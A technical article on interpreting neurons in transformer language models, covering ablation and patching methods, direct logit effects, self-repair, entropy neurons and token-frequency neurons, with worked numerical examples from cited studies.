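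Whether a push towards common words is useful also depends on when it happens. Neuron 2123 belongs to a group of five that nearly always fire together. Where few consensus neurons fired, setting all five to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.4%, so the group had been helping. Where most consensus neurons fired, setting the five to zero lowered perplexity by 0.4%, so the same output weights had been doing slight harm.

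Balogh also compared reading weights alone with reading them together with activations. For each of 160 prompts with a factual answer, he added up the contributions of about 3,040 neurons in the last layer, leaving out the 27 he had already classified, and ranked all the tokens by the result. He did this once using only the output weights and once multiplying each neuron's output weights by its activation on the prompt. The table shows four of the prompts.

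| Prompt (shortened) | Correct next token | Rank from weights alone | Rank with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "300,000 km per" | "second" | 244 | 1 |
| "100 degrees" | "C" | 68 | 1 |
| "France is" | "Paris" | 3,429 | 6,092 |
| "language of Germany" | "German" | 1,402 | 45,848 |

The correct token reached the top ten for 18 prompts when activations were included, mostly prompts whose wording leaves few possible answers, and for none with the weights alone. Some improvement was inevitable, because the weights alone rank tokens the same way for every prompt. For capital cities and languages, the activations often lowered the correct token's rank. GPT-2 small already ranked "German" fourth before its last feed-forward layer, so the information came from earlier in the model, and these neurons on balance worked against "German".

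The study covers one layer of one small model on one type of text. Balogh predicts that larger GPT-2 models have a similar structure in their last layers but hasn't tested this.

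## Testing a claim by changing one neuron

Researchers can calculate a neuron's direct effect on a token's logit from its output weights and recorded activations alone. To measure its total effect on the model's predictions, including any effect through later layers, they change its activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of a normal run. The size and sometimes the sign of the measured effect depend on the value they substitute for the real activation.

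### Choosing the new activation

The table lists five common choices.

| Method | New activation | What it measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The neuron's effect compared with adding nothing | The neuron may rarely be at zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many texts | The effect of departing from its usual level | The average may itself be an unusual value |
| Resample ablation | Its values on other texts, one at a time | The effect of responding to this text and not another | Noisy, and sensitive to the choice of texts |
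| Activation patching | Its value in one chosen run | How much of the difference between two runs passes through the neuron | One pair of runs may not be typical |
| Clamping | A number the researcher picks | What the output weights can do at that strength | The number may exceed anything seen in text |

Zero ablation measures everything the neuron adds, including what it adds on every text, while mean ablation measures only what it adds because of this text. The " again" neuron's direct effect showed the same difference: it was larger compared with zero than compared with the neuron's average.

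McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that zero ablation usually puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, unless training randomly switched off layers. How much this matters depends on the neuron. Zero is a normal value for a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most tokens. But a gated neuron that stays close to −3 may never reach zero, so setting it to zero would give the later layers an input unlike those in training.

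The average can be just as unnatural. A neuron that is at 0 on half of all texts and at 6 on the other half has an average of 3, which it never takes. Suppose the log-odds of some token, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, are −5 when the neuron is at 0, and each unit of activation adds 1. The token's probability is then 0.7% when the neuron is at 0 and 73% when it is at 6. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 3, which gives a probability of 12%. Resample ablation uses both real values and averages the resulting probabilities, which gives 37%.

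McGrath and colleagues think resampling is probably the most principled choice, because every replacement value is one that actually occurs. It is noisy, so they averaged over 15 alternative prompts for each test. They also list noise ablation, which takes the replacement activation from a run with random noise added to the input.

The result of a resampling ablation depends on the replacement texts. If they all describe second attempts, as in "She failed the exam, so she took it", the " again" neuron will have nearly the same activation on all of them, and the ablation will have almost no effect. If the replacements are random web pages, ablating the same neuron could have a large effect.

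Activation patching usually compares two runs that differ in one respect, such as a single word in the prompt. If inserting the neuron's activation from the first run into the second moves the output towards that of the first, the neuron carries some of the difference. But the difference may not arise there. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component can look important in such a test because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier components. They study pairs of models, one fine-tuned from the other, and copy a neuron's weights between them as well as its activation. If the copied weights alone restore part of the fine-tuned model's internal state, that is better evidence that fine-tuning changed something in the neuron itself. Activation patching between two versions of a model can also be used to test neurons aligned with toxicity.

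Clamping, which Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used in 2022 to make GPT-2's text less toxic, is the least informative about ordinary behaviour.

### From a claim to a measurement

The claim "this neuron suppresses ' again'" is too vague to test because it leaves out when the neuron does this and what the effect is compared with.

1. Name the token, the kind of text, the positions in that text and the comparison value. For example: "In English prose, at positions where its activation is above 1, this neuron lowers the probability of ' again' compared with its average activation."
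2. Run the model on ordinary text, and record how often the activation is positive, negative or close to zero, and how large it gets.
3. Predict the direct effect at each position, $(a - \bar a)(w \cdot t)/s$, where $\bar a$ is the average activation.
4. Set the activation to $\bar a$ and run the model again.
5. Subtract the token's log-probability in the ablated run from its log-probability in the normal run. A negative result means the neuron was suppressing the token.
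6. Do the same for other tokens, and for randomly chosen neurons in the same layer whose output weights have a similar norm.
7. Repeat the test on text that played no part in choosing the neuron, the token or the positions.

The result of mean ablation depends on which positions are tested. Suppose that the " again" neuron is at −4 on 5% of tokens, at 2 on 30% and at 0 on the remaining 65%, so its average is 0.4. Each unit of activation changes the logit by −0.3, so compared with that average, the neuron's direct effect is +1.32 in the first group, −0.48 in the second and +0.12 in the third. Weighted by how common the groups are, these effects add up to zero. This is true of any neuron if the normalisation scale $s$ is constant, because differences from an average always average to zero. Testing a claim that a neuron suppresses a token "on average" with mean ablation over all text would therefore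 show almost no average direct effect on the logit, however large the effects at particular positions.

The fifth step uses log-probabilities because a token's logit can fall without the token becoming less likely, if the logits of other tokens fall too. Log-probabilities also show changes in unlikely tokens. A fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 is too small to see on a plot of probabilities, but it lowers the log-probability by 2.3.

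Replacing any neuron's activation changes the state a little, and this alone may lower the probability of " again". Comparing the chosen neuron with others helps distinguish a specific effect from this general disturbance. The comparison neurons should have output weights of similar norm and activations that vary about as much as the chosen neuron's, since setting a nearly constant activation to its average does almost nothing.

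The last step is necessary because someone who tries every neuron in a model on 50 prompts and keeps the one with the largest effect will overestimate that effect. That neuron ranks first partly because it happens to suit those prompts.

For a neuron in the last layer, the measured change should be close to the prediction from the third step, once the softmax has converted the predicted logits to log-probabilities. A mismatch in this layer suggests a mistake in the calculation or an effect through normalisation, which needs a separate test. A mismatch is normal for neurons in earlier layers.

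### The " an" neuron

In one of the clearest single-neuron cases, a team at a 2023 interpretability hackathon intervened on the model first and examined its weights afterwards. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on a word it hasn't produced yet. They needed a prompt where " an" was the top prediction, which was so hard to find in the small GPT-2 that they switched to GPT-2 large. There, a prompt about an apple gave " an" a probability of 64%, and replacing "apple" with "lemon" made " a" the top prediction.

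They then ran the lemon prompt and inserted activations from the apple prompt, one component at a time. Their measure was the share of the difference that each patch restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}$$

where $D$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". If $D$ were 2 for the apple prompt, −2 for the lemon prompt and 0 after patching, the recovery would be 50%.

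Patching the whole feed-forward part of layer 31 restored 49% of the difference. Patching only neuron 892 in that layer restored 50%, so the layer's other neurons together contributed nothing. The logit lens had suggested that this layer produced nearly all of the difference, but patching it left about half unrestored. One possible explanation the team raised is that a later layer, still responding to the lemon prompt, shifted the prediction back towards " a".

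The researchers looked at the neuron's output weights only after choosing it, which makes this a better test of the angle than most. The neuron's dot product with " an" was far above its dot products with most other tokens, and was the highest of any neuron in the model. It also had high dot products with "An", " An" and "an".

The patching result covers one pair of prompts. To see whether the neuron matters elsewhere, the team ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. This correlation could arise even if the neuron had little influence, since the neuron might fire because the residual stream already favours " an". Its input weights align with " an", and the team suspected that part of its role is to boost a signal already present. Ablating the neuron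 across the 10 million tokens would show how much the predictions depend on it.

The team also tried the opposite order, using dot products to find neurons for other tokens. For " though" they found neuron 1921 in layer 28, but its activation was a poor guide to whether the model predicted " though". The neuron also promotes " however", which the model often predicted instead. They got cleaner results by requiring that the neuron have a much higher dot product with its token than with any other token, and that no other neuron have a similarly high dot product with that token. In the five neuron-token pairs that best met both conditions, activation and prediction were strongly correlated. These five are the most favourable cases in the model, and the team said they didn't know whether the dot product measures how much a neuron predicts a token in general.

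### Clamping "dog" and "California"

*Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) also used a vocabulary projection to pick neurons, but it projected their input weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, a gated model, Davies multiplied the linear input weights of all 458,752 neurons by the unembedding matrix and converted the results into token probabilities. For each neuron, he compared the probability of a chosen token with those of the neuron's top 100 tokens. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out for "dog" and also scored highly for "puppy" and for "dog" in other languages. Neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer, stood out for "California", and Sacramento and LA also ranked near the top.

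Davies then clamped each neuron to values from −500 to 500. After "My favourite animal is", the probability of "dog" fell to zero at strongly negative values and rose above 0.9 at strongly positive ones. After "I live in", the probability of "California" moved in the opposite direction, which he calls curious, and came close to 1 at strongly negative values.

The result is less surprising because Davies chose the neuron by its input weights. The "California" neuron's linear input weights point towards the token, but Davies didn't compute the angle between its output weights and the token, so the experiment can't confirm or refute a prediction based on that angle. As he describes it, he clamped the output of the linear input weights, which the gate then multiplies. If the gate term was positive, a negative clamp produced a negative activation, and the output weights must point away from "California".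 In that case the neuron would normally weaken the direction it responds to, like the depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in late layers. If the gate term was negative, the output weights could point towards "California". Recording the gate term and computing the dot product of the output weights with the token direction would show which case is true.

The size of the clamp is a separate problem, and in the last layer we can calculate the effect of a very large one. The " again" neuron has output weights of norm 2. With 1,024 dimensions and a scale $s$ of 3, the residual stream has length $3\sqrt{1024} = 96$. At an activation of −4, the neuron adds a vector of length 8. At −500, it adds one of length 1,000, about ten times as long as the rest of the stream. If that vector is perpendicular to the rest, $s$ rises from 3 to about 31. The neuron then contributes 14.3 to the logit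 of " again", rather than the 150 we would calculate with $s$ fixed at 3, and the contribution of everything else shrinks to about a tenth of what it was.

Making the clamp larger would hardly change anything, because the normalised state already points almost exactly along the output weights, or directly against them. After any prompt, the model would predict nearly the same thing, the token at that end of the neuron's vocabulary projection. An extreme clamp in the last layer is therefore close to another way of reading the weights, and it shows very little about what the neuron does at natural strengths. In OLMo-7B, a different gated model, the largest activation that Gerstner and Schütze reported for their six example neurons was below 19.

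Davies also clamped the "dog" neuron at 145 in the Instruct version of the model, which Meta had fine-tuned to answer questions, and asked for its favourite animal. Of the five unclamped answers he prints, one is about dogs, and the others include elephants, a cat and a sloth. All five clamped answers are about dogs, including one about a breed called "houndshounds". Clamping this neuron, which is in layer 26, can therefore steer the model towards dogs. Without a comparison neuron clamped at the same value, or a record of how strongly this one fires on text about dogs, we can't tell how much it contributes when it isn't clamped.

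### A Sudoku model with a built-in control

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) report a cleaner ablation in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, using a model small enough and a task regular enough that they know exactly what each token means. They trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Apart from a few special markers, each token places one digit in one cell, so there are 81 × 9 = 729 such tokens. The model completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly.

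Their test concerns naked singles, which are empty cells with only one candidate digit left. For every cell and every neuron in the last feed-forward layer, they compared the neuron's average activation when the cell was a naked single with its highest average for any other number of candidates. The difference was close to zero for most cell-neuron pairs. A cutoff of 3.0 picked out 91 neurons, each of which fires when one particular cell is a naked single. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

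Projected onto the vocabulary, the neuron's output weights raise the logits of the nine tokens for its own cell by 3.00 on average, almost equally for all nine digits, and change the logits for other cells by about −0.02. Equal increases can't affect which digit the model prefers for that cell, so the neuron should only make the model more likely to fill in that cell next. Earlier layers have already determined the digit, since the correct one ranks first within its cell in 98.77% of cases before the last feed-forward layer. Describing the neuron correctly requires measuring all nine tokens, because someone who measured only the correct one would probably conclude that the neuron promotes a particular digit, such as a 5 in row 3, column 5.

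For the ablation, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 new boards with two naked singles each. They took the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, set them to their average activation, and looked at both cells in the same run. In the cell about to be filled, the logit of the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability fell by 0.59. In the other cell, the logit of the correct placement rose by 0.66. General damage from the intervention should have affected both cells, so the other cell is a good control.

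The measured drop of 11.4 is nearly four times the 3.00 from the weights, most likely because 3.00 is the change per unit of activation. If so, an activation about 3.8 above average would account for the whole drop, which is plausible for neurons with activation gaps of at least 3.0. The ablation also removed both neurons in the ten cells that had two.

Weights and behaviour rarely agree much better than this. The neurons are in the last layer, the researchers chose them by activation without looking at output weights, and the claim covers both tokens that should change and tokens that shouldn't. The control compares two cells, not two neurons, so it doesn't rule out that ablating some other neuron would also have affected the first cell. Few neurons in a model of ordinary language have such a well-defined set of tokens.

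### Measures that lose the sign

Some studies use an intervention to find influential neurons but measure its result in a way that can't distinguish boosting from suppressing. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for last-layer neurons that affect rare words in Pythia and GPT-2 models. They set each neuron to its average activation, using about 25,000 tokens of web text, and restricted the analysis to correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. A neuron's score was the average absolute change in the model's loss:

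$$\Delta\text{loss}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}^{(i)}\big|$$

Scores were very uneven. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 1.7% of the neurons were highly influential and 87.4% had little influence.

The score uses absolute values, so a neuron whose removal raises the loss on every rare word by 0.2 gets the same score as one whose removal lowers it by 0.2. A neuron whose removal raises the loss by 0.2 on half of the words and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half also gets this score. The paper divides the influential neurons into boosting and suppressing groups of 50 without giving a rule for the division. The rule can't be based on this score, but it could be based on the signed change in the log-probability of rare words.

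The paper also reports cosines between the "weight vectors" of different neurons, rather than between neurons and token directions, but doesn't specify whether these are input or output weights. The average cosine between boosting and suppressing neurons is positive in all five models, from 0.054 to 0.146. This is easy to explain if these are input weights, since the two groups would respond to similar texts, but harder if they are output weights, because neurons with opposite effects on the same words would be expected to add opposing vectors. The values are also small, and in GPT-2 small the average is 0.120, compared with 0.099 between two groups of random neurons.

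*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares effects read from weights with an independent measure of promotion and suppression. It studies the 16 attention heads, which move information between positions, in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. The model has no feed-forward layers and so no neurons in the usual sense.

They measure a head's susceptibility by changing its weights, not its activations. They sample many small random changes to the head's weights, favouring those that keep the model's overall loss low. The susceptibility is negative if the changes that raise the overall loss also tend to make a certain token less likely in its context, in which case the head was probably helping to predict that token. It is positive if those changes tend to make the token more likely, in which case the head was probably working against it.

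Baker and colleagues then multiplied each head's output matrix by the unembedding matrix and averaged the resulting numbers for each token. They expected tokens with high averages to have negative susceptibilities. For every head, they report a very small $r^2$, the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. The slopes were also very small, and their signs differed from head to head, so they rejected the hypothesis.

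This is weak evidence against reading effects from weights, because it relies on an average that isn't well defined. An attention head computes a short list of numbers from the positions it reads, and its output matrix has one column for each number. Flipping the sign of one number and its matching column leaves the head's behaviour unchanged, just as the sign flip does in a gated neuron. But it can change the average, and flipping all the numbers and columns reverses the average's sign. A fair comparison would require computing what the head adds on each text.

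In the two heads tested, susceptibility also had a negligible correlation with the change in a token's loss after zero ablation. Making small changes to a component's weights and removing it completely are different experiments, so they can show effects on different tokens, and both results can be correct.

### When ablation changes little

If ablating a neuron has no visible effect, the neuron may do nothing for the token, or another neuron may duplicate its effect. For example, two last-layer neurons might each add 4 to a token's log-odds, which would be −1 without them.

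| Neurons left in place | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 0.999 | −0.001 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 | −0.049 |
| Neither | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |

Removing either neuron alone lowers the probability by less than 0.05, so testing them separately would make both seem unimportant. Removing both lowers it by 0.73. Kniazev and Fijalkow could have gotten this kind of result in the ten Sudoku cells with two neurons if they had ablated one neuron at a time. The log-odds are more reliable here because they fall by 4 with each removal. Reporting the change in logits alongside the change in probabilities is therefore useful, especially when the original probability is close to 1.

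Duplicates are harder to deal with when the second neuron becomes more active only after the first one is gone. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model of DeepMind's Chinchilla design, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the model's top prediction. Replacing a layer's output removes its direct effect and may disrupt later layers that rely on it, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

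To find out why, they calculated every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual and made up for part of the loss. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, lowered it less once the layer promoting it was gone. The two responses were strongest in the middle of the model, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

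In the second response, a later component stops counteracting the one that was changed, so no backup component is needed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that reacts by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. Setting the early component to zero also removes the later subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the early component's direct effect was $x$. The paper calls this anti-erasure and attributes some of it to small sets of neurons in feed-forward layers. LayerNorm is another source of self-repair.

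In this example, the ablation correctly shows that the model's output would change by only $0.3x$ without the early component. But it would be wrong to conclude that the component's output weights barely affect the token. Someone who looked only at those weights would overestimate the component's influence on the prediction by a factor of more than three.

Anti-erasure is particularly relevant to suppression neurons because the later component in the example is one. It lowers the token's logit only when an earlier component has raised it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that layers which behave like this may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, since they respond to the model's own intermediate computations. To test such a neuron, we would need to ablate it in contexts where earlier components promote the token, because it would probably look inactive in other contexts.

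The 70% figure is for whole layers and may not apply to a single neuron, whose removal is a much smaller disturbance. The method also works for a single neuron. After ablating it, one can add up the changes in the direct effects of all later components. If the neuron's direct effect on a token was +1.0 and the later components' contributions rise by 0.7 in total, the logit falls by only 0.3 because the later components compensate. If their contributions don't change and the logit still hardly moves, the neuron's direct effect must have been small.

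McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, although the direct effects were almost zero. A neuron in an early layer can strongly affect a token's logit even if its output weights are perpendicular to the token's direction, because later layers convert what it adds into something that changes that logit.

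## Effects that do not run through token directions

A neuron in the last layer can affect a model's predictions even when its output weights are nearly perpendicular to every token direction, although it has no later layers to act through. One example is neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, which Gurnee and colleagues found in one of the five Stanford copies of the model while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. It has the 15th-largest weight norm in the model, but the numbers in its vocabulary projection vary less than any other neuron's, so its direct effect is nearly the same for every token. This combination is odd because weight decay should have shrunk these weights if they did nothing for the model's predictions.

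Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose far more than it did for 20 randomly chosen neurons, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron because it made the model's predictions less confident with little effect on which tokens were likely.

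Neuron 2882, one layer earlier, has output weights that point almost the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.886 (an angle of about 152 degrees). Raising its activation lowered the average entropy. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pair in a copy of GPT-2 small, with larger effects.

### How added length flattens a prediction

The model divides the final residual stream by its standard deviation $s$ before it computes the logits. A neuron can therefore change every logit by changing $s$, even if it adds nothing along any token direction.

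Suppose the residual stream has 1,024 entries and $s$ is 3, so its length is 96. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 40 that is perpendicular to the stream and to every token direction. By Pythagoras, the new length is $\sqrt{96^2 + 40^2} = 104$, and $s$ rises to 3.25. The dot product of the stream with each token direction stays the same, but the model divides it by 3.25 instead of 3, so every logit shrinks by about 8%.

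| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 95.0% | 5.54 | 93.8% |
| B | 3 | 4.7% | 2.77 | 5.9% |
| C | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.4% |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises by a fifth, from 0.207 to 0.248. This is the same as raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by a chosen number during text generation. In GPT-2 the order can change slightly, because LayerNorm also adds a learned constant vector after the division, and its contribution to the logits doesn't shrink.

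The example also shows why entropy neurons need large weights. At an activation of −4, the " again" neuron adds a vector of length 8. If that vector were perpendicular to the stream, it would lengthen the stream only from 96 to 96.3 and shrink the logits by about a third of a percent. A perpendicular vector five times as long would shrink them more than 20 times as much.

A neuron that points the opposite way from the entropy neuron can shorten the stream only if the stream already contains a component along the entropy neuron's direction. Suppose that component has length 40 and the stream's total length is 104. Adding 40 in the opposite direction cancels the component and reduces the total length to 96. The scale falls from 3.25 to 3, and the prediction becomes sharper. If the stream contains nothing along that direction, the same addition lengthens it and flattens the prediction. The effect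 of either neuron on confidence therefore depends on what the stream already contains.

This might be why Gurnee and colleagues found that raising neuron 945's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. They take this as a sign that the true mechanism may be more complicated. They also caution that fixing an activation by hand doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty on ordinary text.

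### The null space of the unembedding

Few vectors are almost exactly perpendicular to 50,257 token directions at once. Even if its cosines with them were no larger than chance would produce, a long vector would change the logits noticeably. Stolfo and colleagues looked for a part of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero.

Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which gives a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value. The singular value is the magnitude of the vector of logit changes we get by multiplying the unembedding matrix by a unit vector along that direction. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 of these directions, the singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. The model can therefore write a long vector along the remaining dozen or so directions and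 hardly change any logit directly. The paper calls these directions an effective null space, because in a true null space the logit changes would be exactly zero.

For each neuron in the last layer, they then calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^\top w\|}{\|w\|}$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output weights and the columns of $V_0$ are the 12 directions with the smallest singular values. This is the length of the part of $w$ inside the effective null space, divided by the length of $w$. A random vector would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768} = 0.125$. The output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely inside the null space.

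Stolfo and colleagues suspect that training leaves part of the residual stream unused in this way because of dropout, a training method that sets random entries to zero and so encourages redundant storage of information. Of two versions of a small Pythia model, the one trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the version trained without dropout could still have entropy neurons.

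In the ablation test, freezing $s$ made no significant difference for random neurons, but it removed most of the effect on the loss for some of the six entropy neurons tested. For example, if ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.05 with $s$ free and by 0.01 with $s$ frozen, 80% of the effect depends on the normalisation.

Changes in the normalization scale accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss in GPT-2 small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. All of these models have neurons that write mostly into the null space, so entropy neurons seem to be common. But in Pythia and Gemma, these neurons don't act only on confidence, because most of their effect on the loss remains when the scale can't change.

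### What entropy neurons are for

Stolfo and colleagues also measured how one of these neurons, number 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, affects the loss at its natural activations. Whenever its activation rose above its average, they lowered it to the average and recorded the change in loss. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and greatly reduced it when the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activation there reduced the loss.

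Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small is especially important in repeated text. The researchers repeated 100 tokens of web text, so the model could predict the second copy by looking back at the first. The model became much more confident in the second copy. Fixing the neuron at its average activation from the first copy lowered the entropy further, by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. When the researchers disabled the attention heads that detect repetition, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in the first copy. These results are better evidence of a hedging role than fixing the activation at high values, because they show when the neuron activates and how the predictions change without that extra activation.

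*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons explain why fine-tuned chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It finds that the two kinds of model have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weight norms and logit variances, and concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference. But this evidence is only about weights. The same neuron could fire more often or more strongly after fine-tuning, which would change the model's confidence even if the neuron's output weights stayed the same.

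*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Setting entropy neurons to their average activation switched the model between following the prompt and following its stored knowledge more often than doing the same to 100 sets of random neurons. Normalisation alone can't easily explain this result, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which token ranks first. A model that always picks the top token should therefore give the same answer. Either the neurons also have some direct effect on the logits, or the constant that LayerNorm adds after the division changes which token ranks first when the top logits are close.

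### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons act by changing $s$, they should stop working in a model that doesn't divide by $s$. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model on web text to recover from each change. The finished models predicted text nearly as well as the originals. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies for the same number of steps with LayerNorm unchanged.

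In OpenAI's GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons are numbers 1083, 1108 and 3144 in the last layer. Neuron 945 belongs to a Stanford copy, and neuron numbers don't correspond between separately trained models. The three OpenAI neurons also stood out in the control and in the model without LayerNorm, where they still had large weights and hardly favoured any token.

The neurons' effects differed greatly between the models. In the original model, setting all three neurons to their average activations lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the control, the effect was similar but smaller, and in the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably. This is the strongest evidence for the proposed mechanism. The effect disappeared while the neurons' angles with the token directions stayed about the same, so it can't have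 come from those angles.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons probably accounts for only part of the problem. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the control version of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but its loss was still about 2% lower.

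The same models can be used to test the direct-effect formula, which treats $s$ as fixed. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues calculated the head's effect on the correct token's logit with $s$ fixed, then calculated it again by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing $s$. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the two results were identical.

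A 49% error shows that calculations with a fixed scale can be badly wrong, but the figure doesn't apply directly to neurons. A head can add a much longer vector than a typical neuron and so change $s$ more, and the 100 random neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested showed no significant difference. Some of the error may also be harmless, because if all of a model's logits share a large offset, a change in $s$ also changes that offset, and the change in the offset doesn't affect the probabilities.

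### Neurons that track word frequency

Some neurons act through the logits but spread their effect so widely that no single token is affected much more than the rest. Stolfo and colleagues found what they call token-frequency neurons in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If such a neuron adds 0.05 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit, a token that is 1,000 times as common as another gains about 0.35 relative to it. The effect on any one pair of tokens is small, but it shifts probability between common and rare tokens across the whole vocabulary.

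To find these neurons, the researchers set each last-layer neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the calculation with the frequency pattern in the logits held at its original level. If the effect mostly disappeared, it had depended on that pattern. This is the same method as freezing $s$, except that it fixes the frequency pattern instead of the normalisation scale.

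The sign of the cosine between a neuron's output weights and token directions can be misleading. The output weights of neuron 417 in the last layer of this model favour rare words over common ones, yet raising its activation moves the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of words. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common words more often than they occur. If common words make up 60% of text but the model gives them 80% in some context, lowering their logits by about 1 brings the prediction back to 60%. In a context where the model gives common words only 10%, lowering their logits would move the prediction further from the overall frequencies.

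Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that these neurons are part of a simpler structure. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, they find a single direction in the residual stream whose dot product with each token direction is approximately the logarithm of that token's frequency plus a constant. They compute this direction by fitting a linear model to the unembedding matrix and a table of word counts, without running the language model. They then measure how far the final state points along it, on a scale where 1 would reproduce the training frequencies and 0 means no contribution.

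The number is high when the model has little information for predicting the next word, and it falls as the model reads more text. It is lower when a prompt begins "In the Louvre" than when it begins "In this world". In 200 Wikipedia passages, the researchers changed only this part of the final state of Llama-3.2-3B. The higher they set it, the closer the predictions came to the overall word frequencies. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

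A neuron's angle with the frequency direction can therefore reveal a pattern that a list of its top tokens would hide. Liu and colleagues also claim that a component controls the model's reliance on word frequency exactly to the extent that it writes into this direction. That can't be quite right, because they measure the state after normalisation. If the frequency component is 0.65 when $s$ is 3, an entropy neuron that raises $s$ to 3.25 reduces the frequency component to 0.60 without writing in the frequency direction. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons changed the distance between the model's predictions and the word frequencies more than token-frequency neurons did.

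### Neurons that switch attention heads off

Neurons before the last layer can also affect later attention heads. A head scores each earlier position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted sum of information from those positions. The weights always sum to 1, so a head can't give every position zero weight. Many heads instead put nearly all their weight on a marker at the beginning of the text.

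In the copy of GPT-2 medium that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the vector that the typical head adds when it attends only to this marker is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Suppose a head has equal scores for the marker and one other position, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If a neuron raises the marker's score by 2, the marker's weight rises to 0.88 and the other position's falls to 0.12. The head adds about a quarter as much information from the other position as before.

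Whether a neuron does this depends on an angle, but not one with a token direction. Gurnee and colleagues calculated

$$h = w \cdot (W_Q^\top k_{\text{start}})$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1, $W_Q$ is the matrix the head uses to turn the current state into a query, and $k_{\text{start}}$ is the vector the head compares with that query to score the marker. A positive $h$ means that a positive activation should increase attention to the marker and quieten the head. A negative $h$ means the opposite. Each head has its own matrix, so one neuron can quieten one head and activate another.

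Researchers tested how neuron 3594, the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4, affects head 0 of layer 5. They used path ablation, removing the neuron's contribution only from the input to this head at one position, because setting its activation to zero everywhere would have affected every later component. When the neuron's activation had been positive, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to the marker and increased the norm of the head's output, so the neuron had been partly switching the head off.

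The experiment supports the proposed mechanism for this neuron and head, and the paper gives five more examples. But the experiment measures the head's output, not the model's predictions. The neuron's effect on the logit of " again" depends on what the head would otherwise have added. If the head would have copied information that favours " again", the neuron lowers that token's probability, but in another text the neuron might raise it. The angle between the neuron's output weights and " again" can be the same in both cases.

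### Output that later layers erase

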